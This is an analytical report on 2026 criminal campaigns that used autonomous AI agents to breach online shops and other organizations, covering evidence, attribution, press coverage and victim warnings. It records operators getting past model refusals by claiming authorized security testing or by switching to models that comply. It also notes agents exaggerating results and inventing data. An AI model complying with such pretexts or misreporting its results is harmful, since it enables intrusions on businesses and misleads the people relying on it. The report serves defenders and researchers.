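Reuters identified the companies itself by reviewing the hacker's Cairn activity. Satter did not say whether reporters opened the live panels or read copies. The difference matters somewhat, because anyone who opens a live panel can read everything on it, while copies contain only what the researcher chose to save. Satter also did not say who told the reporters where to look. The published report could not have led them to the panels, but NorForge may have shared the addresses privately, or a reporter may have run the same kind of search as Fagerland.

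Matching a project to a company is often easy because the agents need a web address to attack, and a shop's address usually contains its name. Snorre remarked that one unrelated panel "conveniently" had no recognizable target names, which implies that others did. Identifying the owner is harder when a site carries one company's brand but another company runs it. This turned out to be the case for the engine maker Cummins, one of the three victims that Satter named.

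Reuters had used the same method less than eight weeks earlier. On 27 August it published *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026), about the extortion gang Aur0ra, which had accidentally left a server open to the internet. Gambit and the Singapore company CloudSEK each reported on the server without naming victims. Reuters then read parts of the hackers' conversations with the Cursor agent, which were still online in July, and identified six of the companies. They included Christeyns, a Belgian maker of cleaning products, and Teckentrup, a German maker of garage doors.

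In both cases, a researcher's redactions kept the victims anonymous only until Reuters read the original material, which it did to report on the attacks and ask the companies about them. A criminal could have read the same material without telling anyone.

### What the companies replied

Deere, the farm equipment maker, did not dispute that there had been an incident. It told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". Deere was saying that it had found no sign of such access by then, which does not rule out that it had occurred.

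SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had hit a standalone site that carried only product support information, and that the threat had been contained. Satter paraphrased this reply rather than quoting it. An intruder who gets into a standalone site does not automatically reach the company's other systems, such as the online shop or its payment records.

Cummins replied that it was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" and that an outside vendor ran the website in question. It was the only one of the three that did not confirm a break-in. It is unclear whether "the report" meant the question from Reuters or an earlier notice from someone else. If it meant the question, Reuters warned the company by asking about the attack.

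Two smaller businesses, which Satter did not name, acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them. The other victims listed in the Cairn data did not return messages. Satter did not say how many companies Reuters contacted, but if it contacted all 100 or so, about one in twenty answered.

It is hard to know why a company didn't reply. A small shop may not have a press office as a large company does, and its owner may mistake a message about hackers and AI agents for a fraud attempt. None of the six companies that Reuters identified in August had replied either, but Reuters still named four of them. In October, Satter named only companies that had replied, so all three had been able to comment on the site in question.

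These replies reflect what the companies knew when the article came out. Cummins was still investigating, and Deere's finding could change as it learned more. The first coverage by other outlets added little. The Slashdot post of 19 October contains the same Deere and Cummins statements, word for word, but doesn't indicate who obtained them. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Dupré, 2026), published by Futurism three days later, still described Cummins as investigating.

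### What Reuters checked and what it took from Fagerland

| Point in Satter's article | Basis |
|---|---|
| Identities of the victims | Reuters' own review of the Cairn activity |
| What happened at Deere and SharkNinja | The companies' statements |
| About two dozen malicious Cairn installations | Fagerland |
| Agents working almost entirely alone | Fagerland |
| Cost of the language models | Fagerland's estimate |
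| Number of sites attacked and typical duration | No source given |
| Length of the hacker's instructions | No source given |
| Amount of data taken | Reuters could not establish it |

The points without a stated source may come from Fagerland or from Reuters' own reading of the panels. For example, Satter wrote that the hacker set out the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, about as much as a short paragraph in English. Anyone looking at the panel could have counted the characters.

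Reuters could confirm from the project that Fagerland had described it correctly and that the target was a real company. But if the agent had wrongly recorded a success, Reuters would have read the same false entry as Fagerland. The companies' replies are more valuable for catching such errors, because a company can examine its own systems.

The most important gap is that Reuters could not establish to what extent the break-ins led to data theft. Satter's article supports the claim that the hacker got into more than 100 companies' websites, but leaves open whether customers of Deere, SharkNinja or Cummins lost anything. A different hacker stole the credit card data that Satter reported on, though someone reading quickly could easily attribute that theft to the hacker who got into Deere.

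In August, Reuters had also been unable to determine whether every Aur0ra break-in had led to theft and an extortion attempt, or how much the Cursor agent had contributed to the break-ins.

### Gambit's place in the article

Sela does not appear in Satter's October article. Gambit appears near the end, in a passage about criminals' growing use of AI agents. Satter described the August and September cases in one sentence each, then cited another company, Bitsight, which said that talk of autonomous agents was surging on criminal forums.

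He did not mention that Gambit's September report had prompted Fagerland's search, so people who read only the Reuters article would think the September case was a separate example of the same trend.

Satter also wrote that the attacks in the September case led to breaches at 25 companies, while Sela had reported at least 27. A later correction by Gambit probably doesn't explain the difference, because Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, already gave 27 two days after Gambit published. Satter may have counted differently or mistakenly taken the 25 from "$25 a Company" in Gambit's title, but both are guesses. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reprinted his article with the lower number.

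The difference of two companies matters less than the difference in the periods covered. Satter presented 25 as the result of the whole spree. Sela's 27 covers only the six days from 10 to 15 September, and he wrote that the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July. Sela's figure is the better one to use, together with its dates.

#### Sela's comments in August

When Reuters quoted Sela in August, he was describing a different way of working. The Aur0ra hackers gave the Cursor agent short orders and read its advice, in 28 chat sessions between 8 April and 21 May. They still did the hacking themselves but could skip some manual steps, and Sela estimated that working this way made them up to 50 percent faster. The agent sometimes refused, according to eSecurity Planet, but the hackers got around its refusals by claiming to be running a legitimate security test.

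eSecurity Planet drew a broader conclusion from the case on 28 August. The near-term threat, it suggested, was experienced criminals saving time, and not autonomous agents taking their place. That was a fair reading of the Aur0ra chats. But the operator in the Gambit case had been active since July and was running automated scans that same week, which Gambit would describe less than a month later as part of an almost unattended campaign.

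Fagerland, who had also expected agents to need supervision, told Satter that the technology had clearly moved past that. The contrast with the August case may reflect different tools and targets as well as the passage of time, since the Aur0ra hackers used Cursor against manufacturers and other firms, while both later campaigns used Cairn against online shops. Still, the claim that agents would need supervision at every step was out of date by October.

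### How later coverage changed the story

Other outlets picked up the Reuters article within hours. The Verge's version, which Slashdot quotes, correctly stated that NorForge had found the activity without naming the targets and that Reuters had named them. In other reports, small changes in wording altered the facts.

The Tom's Hardware headline *A Chinese hacker used AI agents to break into more than 100* identifies the hacker as Chinese, but the article uses the correct description, "Chinese-speaking". The language of the instructions does not establish where their author comes from, because people write Chinese in many countries and an attacker can choose a language to mislead investigators.

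The same article makes a more serious mistake about Cairn. The exposed Cairn panels belonged to the attackers, and their exposure allowed Fagerland to watch. The article instead says the agents used exposed Cairn installations to get into the companies. This mistake leads to the wrong remedy, because a password on every panel would have kept Fagerland out without stopping the attacks.

Futurism's headline referred to the hacker as a man, although Satter had used "they" and nobody has established the hacker's sex. Dupré also changed SharkNinja's reply, writing that the company said the site held no sensitive data. Satter had reported only that it carried product support information. Her inference is plausible, since such a site may hold only manuals, but it may also hold customers' requests for help, with names and addresses. The reply Satter reported did not rule that out.

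In Sweden, Colliander wrote that there were "över 100" (over 100) victim companies, but the photo caption above the text gives "hundratals" (hundreds), at least double the number that Reuters had reported. The Italian headline of Punto Informatico's *Hacker viola 100 siti con un esercito di agenti AI* adds that the hacker did this "senza fare nulla" (without doing anything). Satter had written that the hacker did almost none of the work, and somebody still had to decide what the agents were for, write the instructions and pay for the models.

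Most of these changes are in headlines and captions, which have to be short and which many people read without the article. Ya Libnan's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals of Israeli startup used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack* (2026) reprinted the text of the August Reuters story accurately, but its headline was even further from the truth, describing the criminals as part of Gambit, the Israeli start-up that had exposed them.

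## What the records prove about breaches, human involvement and identity

The logs and panels are good evidence that AI agents broke into many companies. They are weaker evidence of how much work people did, and even weaker evidence of who they were.

### Whether the agents got in

According to Mirko Zorz, the model itself determines when a Cairn project has met its goal, and nobody else has to confirm it. "GOAL MET" in the diagram that Snorre published is the agents' own assessment of their work.

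A false report that the goal has been met is harder to catch than an earlier mistake, because the project then ends and no agent takes a further step that could expose the error. If an agent wrongly reports halfway through a project that a password works, another agent will probably try the password, fail, and post that on the board.

Agents sometimes overstate their results. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on spies who used Claude Code. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack*, an assessment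 of the case by the security company CYFIRMA, the attackers tried nearly thirty organizations and got into only some of them.

The Cairn agents in the Gambit case, and probably those in the NorForge case, ran on a DeepSeek model about a year newer. Anthropic's findings are a reason to expect some false reports from these agents, but we can't use them to estimate how many.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't give a rate either. In a case that Unit 42 described in July, attackers tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an agent. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that Unit 42 could confirm success at only three. Most of the other attempts probably failed and looked like failures, and a few may have succeeded without leaving proof, so the low count doesn't mean that the agent falsely claimed the rest as successes.

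Amazon's investigation of the attacks on universities is more encouraging about the agents' honesty, or at least about how easily an observer can spot a failure. Its analysts found the operator's open Cairn server on 10 September, about three weeks before Fagerland started finding panels. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes one attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that spent more than six hours guessing logins. Amazon could tell from the records that both had failed. The agents' one success, finding a flaw in the medical imaging program, was real, since the program's maintainers fixed the flaw after Amazon contacted them.

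In the Gambit case, the agents' reports that Sela's team could check were accurate, but such checks are better at confirming true reports than at exposing false ones. Finding stolen card numbers on the staging server confirms an agent's report that it took them. But if an agent reports getting into a shop and the server holds nothing from that shop, the report may be false, or the agent may have got in and taken nothing. The reports that Gambit could check may therefore have been more accurate than the rest.

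For the rest, Gambit relied on signs such as a response from a victim's server indicating that a request had succeeded. This is better evidence than an agent's summary because the harness records the response and the model doesn't write it. It can still mislead, since some websites send the standard success code with a page saying the request was refused. A person or model reading the log carelessly could mistake that for a break-in.

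NorForge had less to compare the reports with. Apart from the intruders' tools on some of the sites, the main outside evidence is that four of the companies, about 4 percent, acknowledged an incident to Reuters.

The four confirmations are stronger evidence than that percentage suggests, because Satter reported no denials. If half of the agents' success reports were false, and the companies that gave a definite answer were a fair sample, there would be only a one in 16 chance that all four would confirm a break-in. But they were probably not a fair sample, because a company that investigated and found nothing had less reason to reply to a reporter than one that knew it had a problem. The replies therefore make it very unlikely that the agents invented their successes wholesale, but there could still be a fair number of false reports among the hundred.

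A count of goals met may also understate the number of compromises. If a project's goal is lasting control of a shop's server and the agents only manage to read some customer accounts, the project fails and the count would leave it out, even though the shop was compromised.

### Access, lasting access and theft

News reports on the two cases use "breach" and "hack" for different outcomes. Access means an intruder got into a system at least once. The access is lasting if the intruder can return without repeating the attack, for instance through a webshell or a new account. Data theft means the intruder copied data out.

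| Outcome | Good evidence for it | Gambit case | NorForge case, AIA0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's confirmation, or a reply that only an intruder could have obtained | At least 27 companies in six days | More than 100 companies, of which four acknowledged an incident |
| Lasting access | A working webshell, account or skimmer | Skimmers on live websites | Intruders' tools on some of the sites |
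| Data theft | Stolen data in the attacker's possession | At least 600,000 card records from two companies | Not established |

Gambit has good evidence at every level of harm, but for fewer companies at the more serious levels. NorForge has plenty of evidence of access and some of lasting access. A skimmer is hard to classify because it is a form of lasting access that becomes theft as soon as a customer pays. An investigator who finds one on a busy shop can be fairly sure that theft has occurred, even without seeing a stolen card number.

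Unit 42's November report on other users of Cairn has examples of each outcome. The attackers it describes ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organizations, and gained access or took data at ten. At a semiconductor company, they gained lasting access by creating administrator accounts and a long-lived API token, which works like an API key. At a US teachers' union, Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records, about 31,000 contacts and staff members' scrambled passwords. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), Unit 42 had not established that the attackers copied every record they could reach.

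The attackers also overwrote a live document for a ballot on standards at an industry standards body, according to Mirko Zorz. None of the three terms covers this, because an intruder who changes a document may do serious harm without stealing anything or ever returning. The terms also don't cover the deletion of tables at the bicycle retailer in the Gambit case.

Unit 42's total combines access and theft, so "10 of 19" doesn't mean that ten organizations lost data. It also isn't a success rate for the 25 operations, because Unit 42 could not match every operation to a target. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026) also combines access and theft.

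### How much people did

According to Satter's paraphrase, which Claims Journal reprinted, Fagerland called his find real-life evidence that agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. One well-documented intrusion would be enough to prove this claim about what agents can do. Readers could easily mistake it for the much broader claim that people had almost nothing to do with the campaign. Looking separately at how the attackers chose targets, got in, and used their access helps in judging either claim.

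#### Choosing the targets

People set the direction in both cases, even if a script found the shops and wrote the tasks in the NorForge case. The agents' instructions in that case also included the human operator's preferred tactics.

In the attacks on universities, the operator supplied a list of network addresses and a goal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). The attackers Unit 42 described often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

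A short instruction can follow a lot of preparation, though. One of Unit 42's tasks, against a semiconductor equipment supplier, came with addresses for the company's remote-access system, the names of user groups and their shared passwords. Somebody had collected all this beforehand, and measuring human involvement by what the agents did after the task began would miss that work.

An agent can also choose what to attack. In Unit 42's July case, the operator sent a single instruction through the messaging service Telegram, and the agent later concluded that the software it was attacking offered too few opportunities. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent then compared ten families of products, partly by how widely organizations used them, and switched to a more promising one without any person telling it to. But it was choosing a kind of software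 to attack, which is quite different from deciding to rob shops rather than spy on universities.

#### Getting in

The claim of autonomy is strongest for the intrusion. If a project runs from its opening task to its goal without a human hint on the board, nobody used Cairn to steer it. Someone could have helped by attacking the same site with another program, but doing so for hundreds of shops would have little point.

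Amazon's case supports Fagerland's claim better than his own most impressive example does. Both accounts are probably accurate, but only Amazon's has outside confirmation of the flaw that the agents found. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief for the investigation, said the agents worked "without the operator choosing each next step". The attacker then used the same flaw to get into a second university.

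Sela later told Greig that Cairn has "no internal structuring for cybersecurity" and is less predictable than more specialized tools, which helps explain why the agents deserve credit for the route. A program with a built-in plan of attack might need the model only to fill in details, but Cairn's agents also have to work out the plan.

Some operators do add their own structure. The attackers Unit 42 described ran a modified version of Cairn with a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. Their agents mostly used familiar flaws, such as weak passwords and missing access checks. In Unit 42's view, autonomous AI had increased the number and reach of attacks, but not their complexity. This view fits the many routine successes that NorForge watched better than it fits the medical imaging flaw, which was new.

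People can also intervene between projects. The attackers Unit 42 described seem to have compared models, using the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro to retry targets that had withstood V4 Flash. Each attempt might look completely unattended on the panel, and an observer would have to compare projects to discover that somebody had noticed the failures and changed the model.

Human operators also contribute by choosing a model that will comply, as the operator in the Gambit case did. Unit 42's attackers told their models that the work was authorized security testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. Once an operator has found a model that complies, refusals no longer interrupt the agents, and the attacks look more autonomous.

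#### Using the access

The 1,951 prompts in the Gambit case suggest that people were busiest after the agents had found something. Sela printed fifteen examples. About ten start an attack or push the agent towards a way in, while the last five deal with code on a victim's website or with removing traces. In one, the operator told the agent that it had put a piece of code in the wrong place on a page, a correction that required understanding the work. The fifteen examples were chosen for a report and are not a random sample, but they make it hard to argue that the operator only watched.

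All of these prompts went to Hermes, so an observer of the Cairn projects would not have seen any of the conversation. The operator of AIA0001 may have done much less than the operator in the Gambit case, or may have done similar work in another program that Fagerland could not see.

In Anthropic's 2025 case, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the operation, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points per target, according to HSToday's *Chinese state hackers weaponized AI to launch dozens of autonomous cyberattacks*. If the operator in the Gambit case attacked 480 to 720 companies, the average was about three or four prompts per company. By this rough comparison, human involvement per target had changed little in a year.

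However, the averages probably include many shops about which the operator in the Gambit case typed nothing, because the agents had found no weakness there. If all the prompts concerned 100 promising companies, for example, each would have received about 20 on average. The change in scale is clearer, since the spies in 2025 attacked about 30 organizations, while the operators in the Gambit and NorForge cases each attacked hundreds.

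Neither case shows that agents can run a criminal business from the first scan to the final sale. In the Gambit case, a person helped turn access into stolen cards. Nobody has reported how the operator of AIA0001 meant to make money from the access. But an agent that needs help only after it has broken in is still dangerous, because the operator can ignore the failed break-ins and spend time only on the successful ones.

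### Whether the two cases had the same operator

The second campaign started three days after Sela's report and had a good deal in common with the Gambit case, so the same operator may have carried on.

| Feature | Gambit case | NorForge case, AIA0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the instructions | Chinese | Chinese |
| Model behind Cairn | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the logs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from worker names |
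| Anthropic product | Claude Opus 4.6, used through Hermes | Claude Code, from a worker name |
| Other harnesses | Strix and Hermes | Invisible on a Cairn panel, unless mentioned there |
| Targets | Online shops, preferably with custom software | Mostly online shops with good traffic and a working checkout |
| Cairn projects | 105 in six days | More than 1,100 in about three weeks |
| Use of the access | Card theft and skimmers | Apparently kept for later |
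| Known dates | July to at least 22 September | 25 September to at least mid-October |

The timing is the most suggestive of these. Gambit had tried to get the attacker's servers taken down, and an operator who lost one would need a replacement, which would explain a fresh start on 25 September. The increase from 18 projects a day to about 52 would then be the same person expanding a method that had worked.

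But anyone who read Sela's report also learned that someone had stolen hundreds of thousands of card records with free software and cheap models. Fagerland used the report as a lead, and a different criminal could have read it and decided to try the same tools. The start date may also be a coincidence, since the operator could have been preparing the list of shops for weeks.

The other similarities are weaker evidence if many attackers share them. Anyone can download Cairn and buy access to DeepSeek, and by September several groups were doing so. The attackers Unit 42 observed wrote in Chinese and ran Cairn on DeepSeek and GLM. The operator who attacked the universities also wrote in Chinese, and started on 8 September, two days before the run of Cairn attacks Gambit studied most closely. Greig also reports that Google had seen Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies.

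The tools in the July case overlap even more with those in the Gambit case, although accounts of the July case don't mention Cairn. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* and IT Brew report that the Chinese-speaking attacker in July ran Hermes with DeepSeek and also tried GLM and Claude Code. This overlap alone is not enough to conclude that the same person robbed the shops.

The shared Anthropic name is weaker still. If AIA0001's Claude Code worker was running DeepSeek, the two campaigns had only a brand in common.

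The choice of targets is better evidence. The attackers that Unit 42 described went after chipmakers, defense bodies and civil society groups, and those that Amazon described went after universities, so a campaign against hundreds of shops stands out. But if the operator in the Gambit case was behind any of the panels that Fagerland found, the card thief whom Satter mentioned fits the known motive at least as well as AIA0001 does. In late November, SOCRadar also described a server with Cairn records on it that belonged to another card thief.

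Snorre links the cases by method, in that Gambit's report prompted his search. Sela could not have connected the two campaigns in September because the second had not begun. In November, he discussed Cairn's design with Greig.

The two firms could probably settle the question by comparing their evidence. Gambit has the operator's messages, tools and stolen data, and NorForge has the instructions from the panels. The same unusual phrase in both sets of instructions would be a strong clue. A reused password, or skimmers that send cards to the same address, would be close to proof. An attacker who read Sela's report may have changed all of these, so finding no match would not prove that the operators were different people.

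It is reasonable to suspect that the same operator ran both campaigns. The timing and the shops make this more likely than it would be for two Cairn campaigns picked at random, but the evidence is too weak to justify adding their victims together as one person's work.

### Language, nationality and the state

The Chinese instructions are good evidence that their writer knew Chinese or used a model that could write it, but they don't show the writer's nationality or employer. The writer may not have been the operator, because criminals can copy and reuse instructions. Cairn also became known through a contest run by a Chinese company, so Chinese speakers in any country had an early chance to hear about it.

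To go further, investigators need other clues. Amazon noted that the operator of the Cairn server wrote in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China and Singapore, and that the timestamps followed China Standard Time. The targets were universities in East Asia outside mainland China. Bot Mutiny reports that, on this evidence, Amazon attributed the attacks with only moderate confidence to a "Chinese-nexus" actor. The term means some connection with China and is deliberately looser than "Chinese government". The time zone is only modest evidence, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia keep the same time as Beijing and anyone can set a server's clock differently.

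Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the campaign it tracks as CL-STA-1238 was intelligence collection linked to China, carried out by one operator or a small team. According to EconoTimes, Unit 42 cited the Chinese instructions, the Chinese models and the choice of targets, but said the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved.

Unit 42's argument depends heavily on the targets. Of the 19 organizations, seven were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defense or defense policy, and four in human rights and civil society. A government might want to know what such organizations are doing, and an ordinary thief would struggle to make money from most of them. The shops AIA0001 targeted suggest a thief rather than a government. The rest of Unit 42's argument rests on the language and the models, which AIA0001 shares with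 many criminals.

The November cases give mixed support to Snorre Fagerland's presumption that state hackers would know how to secure a dashboard, unlike the apparently money-minded groups he found. Unit 42 published a picture of the login page on the attackers' Cairn server, and Fagerland's search for open panels would have missed a server like that. But the operator who attacked the universities, apparently without seeking money, had left Cairn open to anyone. Groups interested in spying can evidently be careless too, so the absence of one from Fagerland's panels in early October is slightly more informative than he allowed.

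A financial motive does not rule out state backing either, since North Korea's hackers steal money for their government. But there is no positive evidence that a state backed AIA0001, and the simpler explanation is that somebody wanted to make money from online shops.

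## How victims were warned and the attackers' servers reported

Companies can remove intruders without identifying them, but only once they know they have been breached. In the Gambit case, Sela's team had contacted many of the affected organizations by the time it published its report on 22 September. In the NorForge case, companies were still being warned when the findings came out on 19 October.

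### What the two firms did

Sela wrote that Gambit had "reached out to many of the affected organizations" and taken steps to take down the attacker's infrastructure. He thanked the Shadowserver Foundation, Daniel Gordon and other industry partners for helping to notify victims, take down servers and do research, but did not say who did what. Shadowserver is a nonprofit that collects data on insecure and hacked systems and sends it to people who can fix them.

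Skimmers were still running on some shops' websites when Sela published. The owners may not have received a warning, may have ignored it, or may have removed the skimmer only for the attacker's software to put it back. Sela also described the campaign as still active, so either the takedown had not yet succeeded or the operator had other servers.

NorForge gave a similar but less detailed account in October. According to Radar Digital, it said it was working with Reuters to notify the affected organizations and get the malicious panels offline. It is unclear from that statement when the first warning went out, how many companies received one, and whether NorForge, Reuters or somebody else sent them. Security firms seldom publish such details, so their absence doesn't suggest that any victims went unwarned.

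Reuters had already identified the victims, and its requests for comment may have served as warnings, since a reporter who asks a company about a break-in at a particular website tells it where to look. But such questions usually go to the press office and may leave out details a technician needs, such as the location of a webshell.

It is not known whether Reuters was the first to warn any of the companies. Deere had taken remedial action by the time it replied, but it could have found the intrusion itself, heard from NorForge, or acted on the reporter's question. The victims that never answered Reuters may still have read its message and checked their systems.

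### How a warning reaches the right person

An agent's records usually contain a target's web address. To warn the owner, someone has to use that address to find a person who can change the website. The address's public registration record may name the owner, but many owners use a privacy service to hide their names. The website's contact page often leads to customer service. Some companies list a contact for reporting security problems in a file called security.txt, at a standard place on their website. If there is no such file, the sender can try the company that hosts the site or the country's computer emergency response team, which handles such reports.

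A warning can also reach a company without reaching the people who can act on it. For example, another firm ran the Cummins website that the agents attacked, so a message to Cummins would have helped only once somebody passed it on to that firm.

The recipient then has to believe that the message is genuine. A careful sender includes details that the company can check, such as the time of the intrusion and the name of a file that should not be on its server. The sender asks for no password or payment, and suggests that the recipient call back on a number found independently. The sender also leaves stolen passwords out of the first email, because it is not yet clear who will read it.

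It also helps to separate what the sender knows from what the sender suspects. DIVD, a Dutch volunteer organization that warns others about security problems, did this after Operation Endgame, an international police operation against cybercrime. It told organizations it knew "for sure" that criminals running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had used email addresses and passwords associated with the organizations' domains, but it described the purpose only as likely. A warning based on Cairn's records could likewise distinguish a known attack from a suspected theft of data.

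#### Warning many companies at once

A person can write individually to 27 companies, or with more effort to 100, but warning many more requires a system like Shadowserver's. It regularly sends network owners lists of the problems it finds on their networks, and sends national response teams the lists for their countries. Recipients already know the sender, so they don't have to decide each time whether the message is genuine.

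One of these lists covers websites that Shadowserver or its partners have verified as compromised, as well as devices on which Shadowserver has detected webshells. Each entry includes the reason for its listing and is rated critical by default. The list would suit the findings in both cases, though Sela did not say whether Gambit's data went into it.

Shadowserver also warns that a webshell may still be on a server even if its reported address returns the standard "not found" reply. Attackers can program webshells to give that reply to everyone but themselves, so the owner needs to check the files on the server itself.

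These lists work best for organizations that run their own networks. A small shop usually rents space from a hosting company, which receives the list instead. The shop then relies on the host to forward a warning that the host may consider routine.

DIVD has also let organizations look themselves up. In an earlier case, for another part of Operation Endgame, it offered lists of domains with the number of records found for each. One list covered WordPress websites that attackers had compromised, and another covered the email domains of those sites' administrators. An organization that found its domain on a list could write to DIVD for more data. This let DIVD alert people without giving out their passwords.

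But anyone who can download such a list also learns which organizations have a problem. NorForge could not safely have published a list of AIA0001's victims, for the same reason that it redacted its report.

The service that issued a stolen API key can cancel it, so one message to a payment company could protect many shops at once. Banks can replace stolen cards without waiting for the shop to write to its customers. Neither measure removes the intruder from the shop's website, so the shop still needs its own warning.

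### Hosting companies and model providers

To get a server taken offline, an investigator looks up which hosting company's network its address belongs to and sends that company evidence. The company can then suspend the customer. Hosting companies differ in how quickly they read such complaints, and even an honest one has to check that the customer is not a legitimate penetration tester.

According to Radar Digital, some panels remained accessible during NorForge's investigation, and their removal depended on how the hosting providers responded. Because AIA0001 preferred one network, a single host could have removed many of the panels or, by not responding, left them all online. It is unclear how Cgi Global, the company the network is registered to, responded.

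If a host does nothing about a complaint, the next option is to contact the larger network that connects it to the internet. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes one such company, the German provider aurologic, which supplied connections and data center services to many hosting networks that Recorded Future ranked among the top sources of malicious servers. One of its customers, Aeza Group, was under sanctions. A complaint to such a provider could have more effect than a complaint about one server, but cutting off a whole network also harms its innocent customers. The report does not mention Cgi Global, and having a few criminal customers does not make a host comparable to the networks it describes.

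Companies that supply language models can also disrupt a campaign, since agents stop working without access to a model. In the Gambit case, the operator bought that access through OpenRouter, which could have closed the account. Anthropic, whose Claude model coordinated the campaign, could have refused the requests that reached it. The agents' logs show calls to models until about 15 September, so the operator still had access a week before Gambit published.

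According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company generally disrupts the operations it identifies, uses what it learns to improve its safeguards, and shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That period includes the first weeks of the Gambit case, but the overlap alone does not show that Anthropic had noticed this operator. It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenRouter or DeepSeek closed any accounts in either case.

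Closing an account would probably have delayed the attacks rather than stopped them. The operator in the Gambit case had already switched models when newer ones refused, and could have opened another account. DeepSeek also releases models that other companies can run, so a ban would not have ended access to them. Withdrawing an older model that complies too readily would affect every attacker who uses it, but legitimate customers would lose it too.

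### Watching or intervening

Fagerland had a harder choice than Gambit about when to act, because he could see attacks that might still fail.

A quick takedown interrupts whatever the agents are doing from that panel. In the October campaign, the agents broke into nearly five companies a day, so a week's delay meant more than 30 new victims. At that rate, there would be about 67 victims over the two weeks that Fagerland watched. These numbers are an upper limit on what an early takedown could have prevented, because Fagerland did not find all the panels at once, he needed time to understand them, and the hosts had to cooperate.

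The argument for waiting is that a takedown also alerts the operator, who can then rent another server, add a password and continue unobserved. This could have happened in the NorForge case, since Snorre saw new panels come online quickly and linked many of them to the same attackers. Removing one of AIA0001's 14 panels would have stopped about four attempts at a time and might have left him unable to watch the others.

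But an observer can copy the list of victims before reporting the panel, so watching after that is useful mainly for finding future victims and learning more about the operator. Future victims benefit only if somebody warns them, and the knowledge about the operator has to be worth the break-ins that happen in the meantime. A short wait is therefore much easier to defend than a long one. A few days may be enough to find the related panels and report them together.

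Warning the victims without touching the panels is a compromise, but the operator may still notice dozens of shops removing their webshells in the same week and wonder how they knew.

Unlike Gambit's records, live monitoring offers the chance to warn a company before the agents get in. A successful attack took most of a day, so there was often some time, though a small shop may take longer than that to read a warning email. To prevent five break-ins, somebody would have had to reach all of the 57 or so shops that the agents started on each day, or pick out the few where they had found a promising weakness.

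Waiting is also riskier when a panel is open, because other criminals can use the passwords on it. The case for a quick takedown is therefore stronger than in a police operation where only investigators can see the evidence. Keeping the panels' addresses secret protects victims only partly, since anyone can find the panels independently.

#### What an observer may do

In 2020 guidance, the US Department of Justice said that passively reading openly accessible criminal forums carries little risk under federal criminal law, but warned against getting in with stolen credentials or by exploiting a flaw. The law is less clear about reading a Cairn panel, which differs from a forum because its owner never meant strangers to read it. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, a US appeals court reasoned that the federal hacking law probably does not cover access to websites open to the public.

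Other countries define illegal access differently, and the server's location may matter as well as the researcher's. Norway's penal code, for example, punishes anyone who gains access to a computer system by breaking a protection or by another unjustified method. Opening a page that requires no password breaks no protection, but a lawyer could still argue that the method was unjustified.

Fagerland's reading of the panels therefore seems much easier to defend than using the attacker's visible root login would have been. It is less clear whether checking the exposed secrets was justified. Tools of this kind often test a key by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it, which uses the victim's key without permission. If NorForge's tool did that, the best justification is that the result helped decide which companies most urgently needed a warning.

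The panel had no password, so an outsider could presumably also have added misleading hints or stopped projects. This might have protected some shops, but it would have meant altering data on someone else's computer, and a researcher who misjudged a panel might sabotage a legitimate security test.

On the same day that NorForge published, VULONE published *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, about an operator who ran 66 operations in sixteen days and reached 48 systems. The title refers to hacking the attackers' infrastructure, but the summary describes a single exposed server whose contents had leaked onto the open internet. The difference between hacking a server and reading what it exposes matters legally, even if the stolen files are the same.

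Governments can authorize private researchers to do more than they may do on their own. *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in August gave the US Department of Homeland Security until around 11 October to set up a program for such operations. Fagerland was watching the panels at that time, but nothing connects NorForge with the program. According to Risky Bulletin's summary of the rules, a participating company must immediately notify the department if it finds evidence of an imminent attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. An ordinary online shop is unlikely to qualify as critical infrastructure.

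Cimpanu's newsletter also pointed out that the memo does not provide for coordination with international partners, so a contractor could accidentally disrupt an operation by Europol or Interpol. An ordinary takedown can do the same, because a researcher who reports a panel may not know that police are watching it, and the host may destroy evidence by wiping the server. Contacting the police first can prevent this, but it adds delay.

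The ethical guidance is less specific. The Menlo Report, which the Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 for researchers who study computer networks, recommends that they weigh benefits against harms and mitigate harms that occur. By that standard, an observer with permission to look at a panel also has to consider the people whose passwords are on it, who never agreed to the study and may be the only ones who can still prevent further damage.

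### The delayed report on the Mexican agencies

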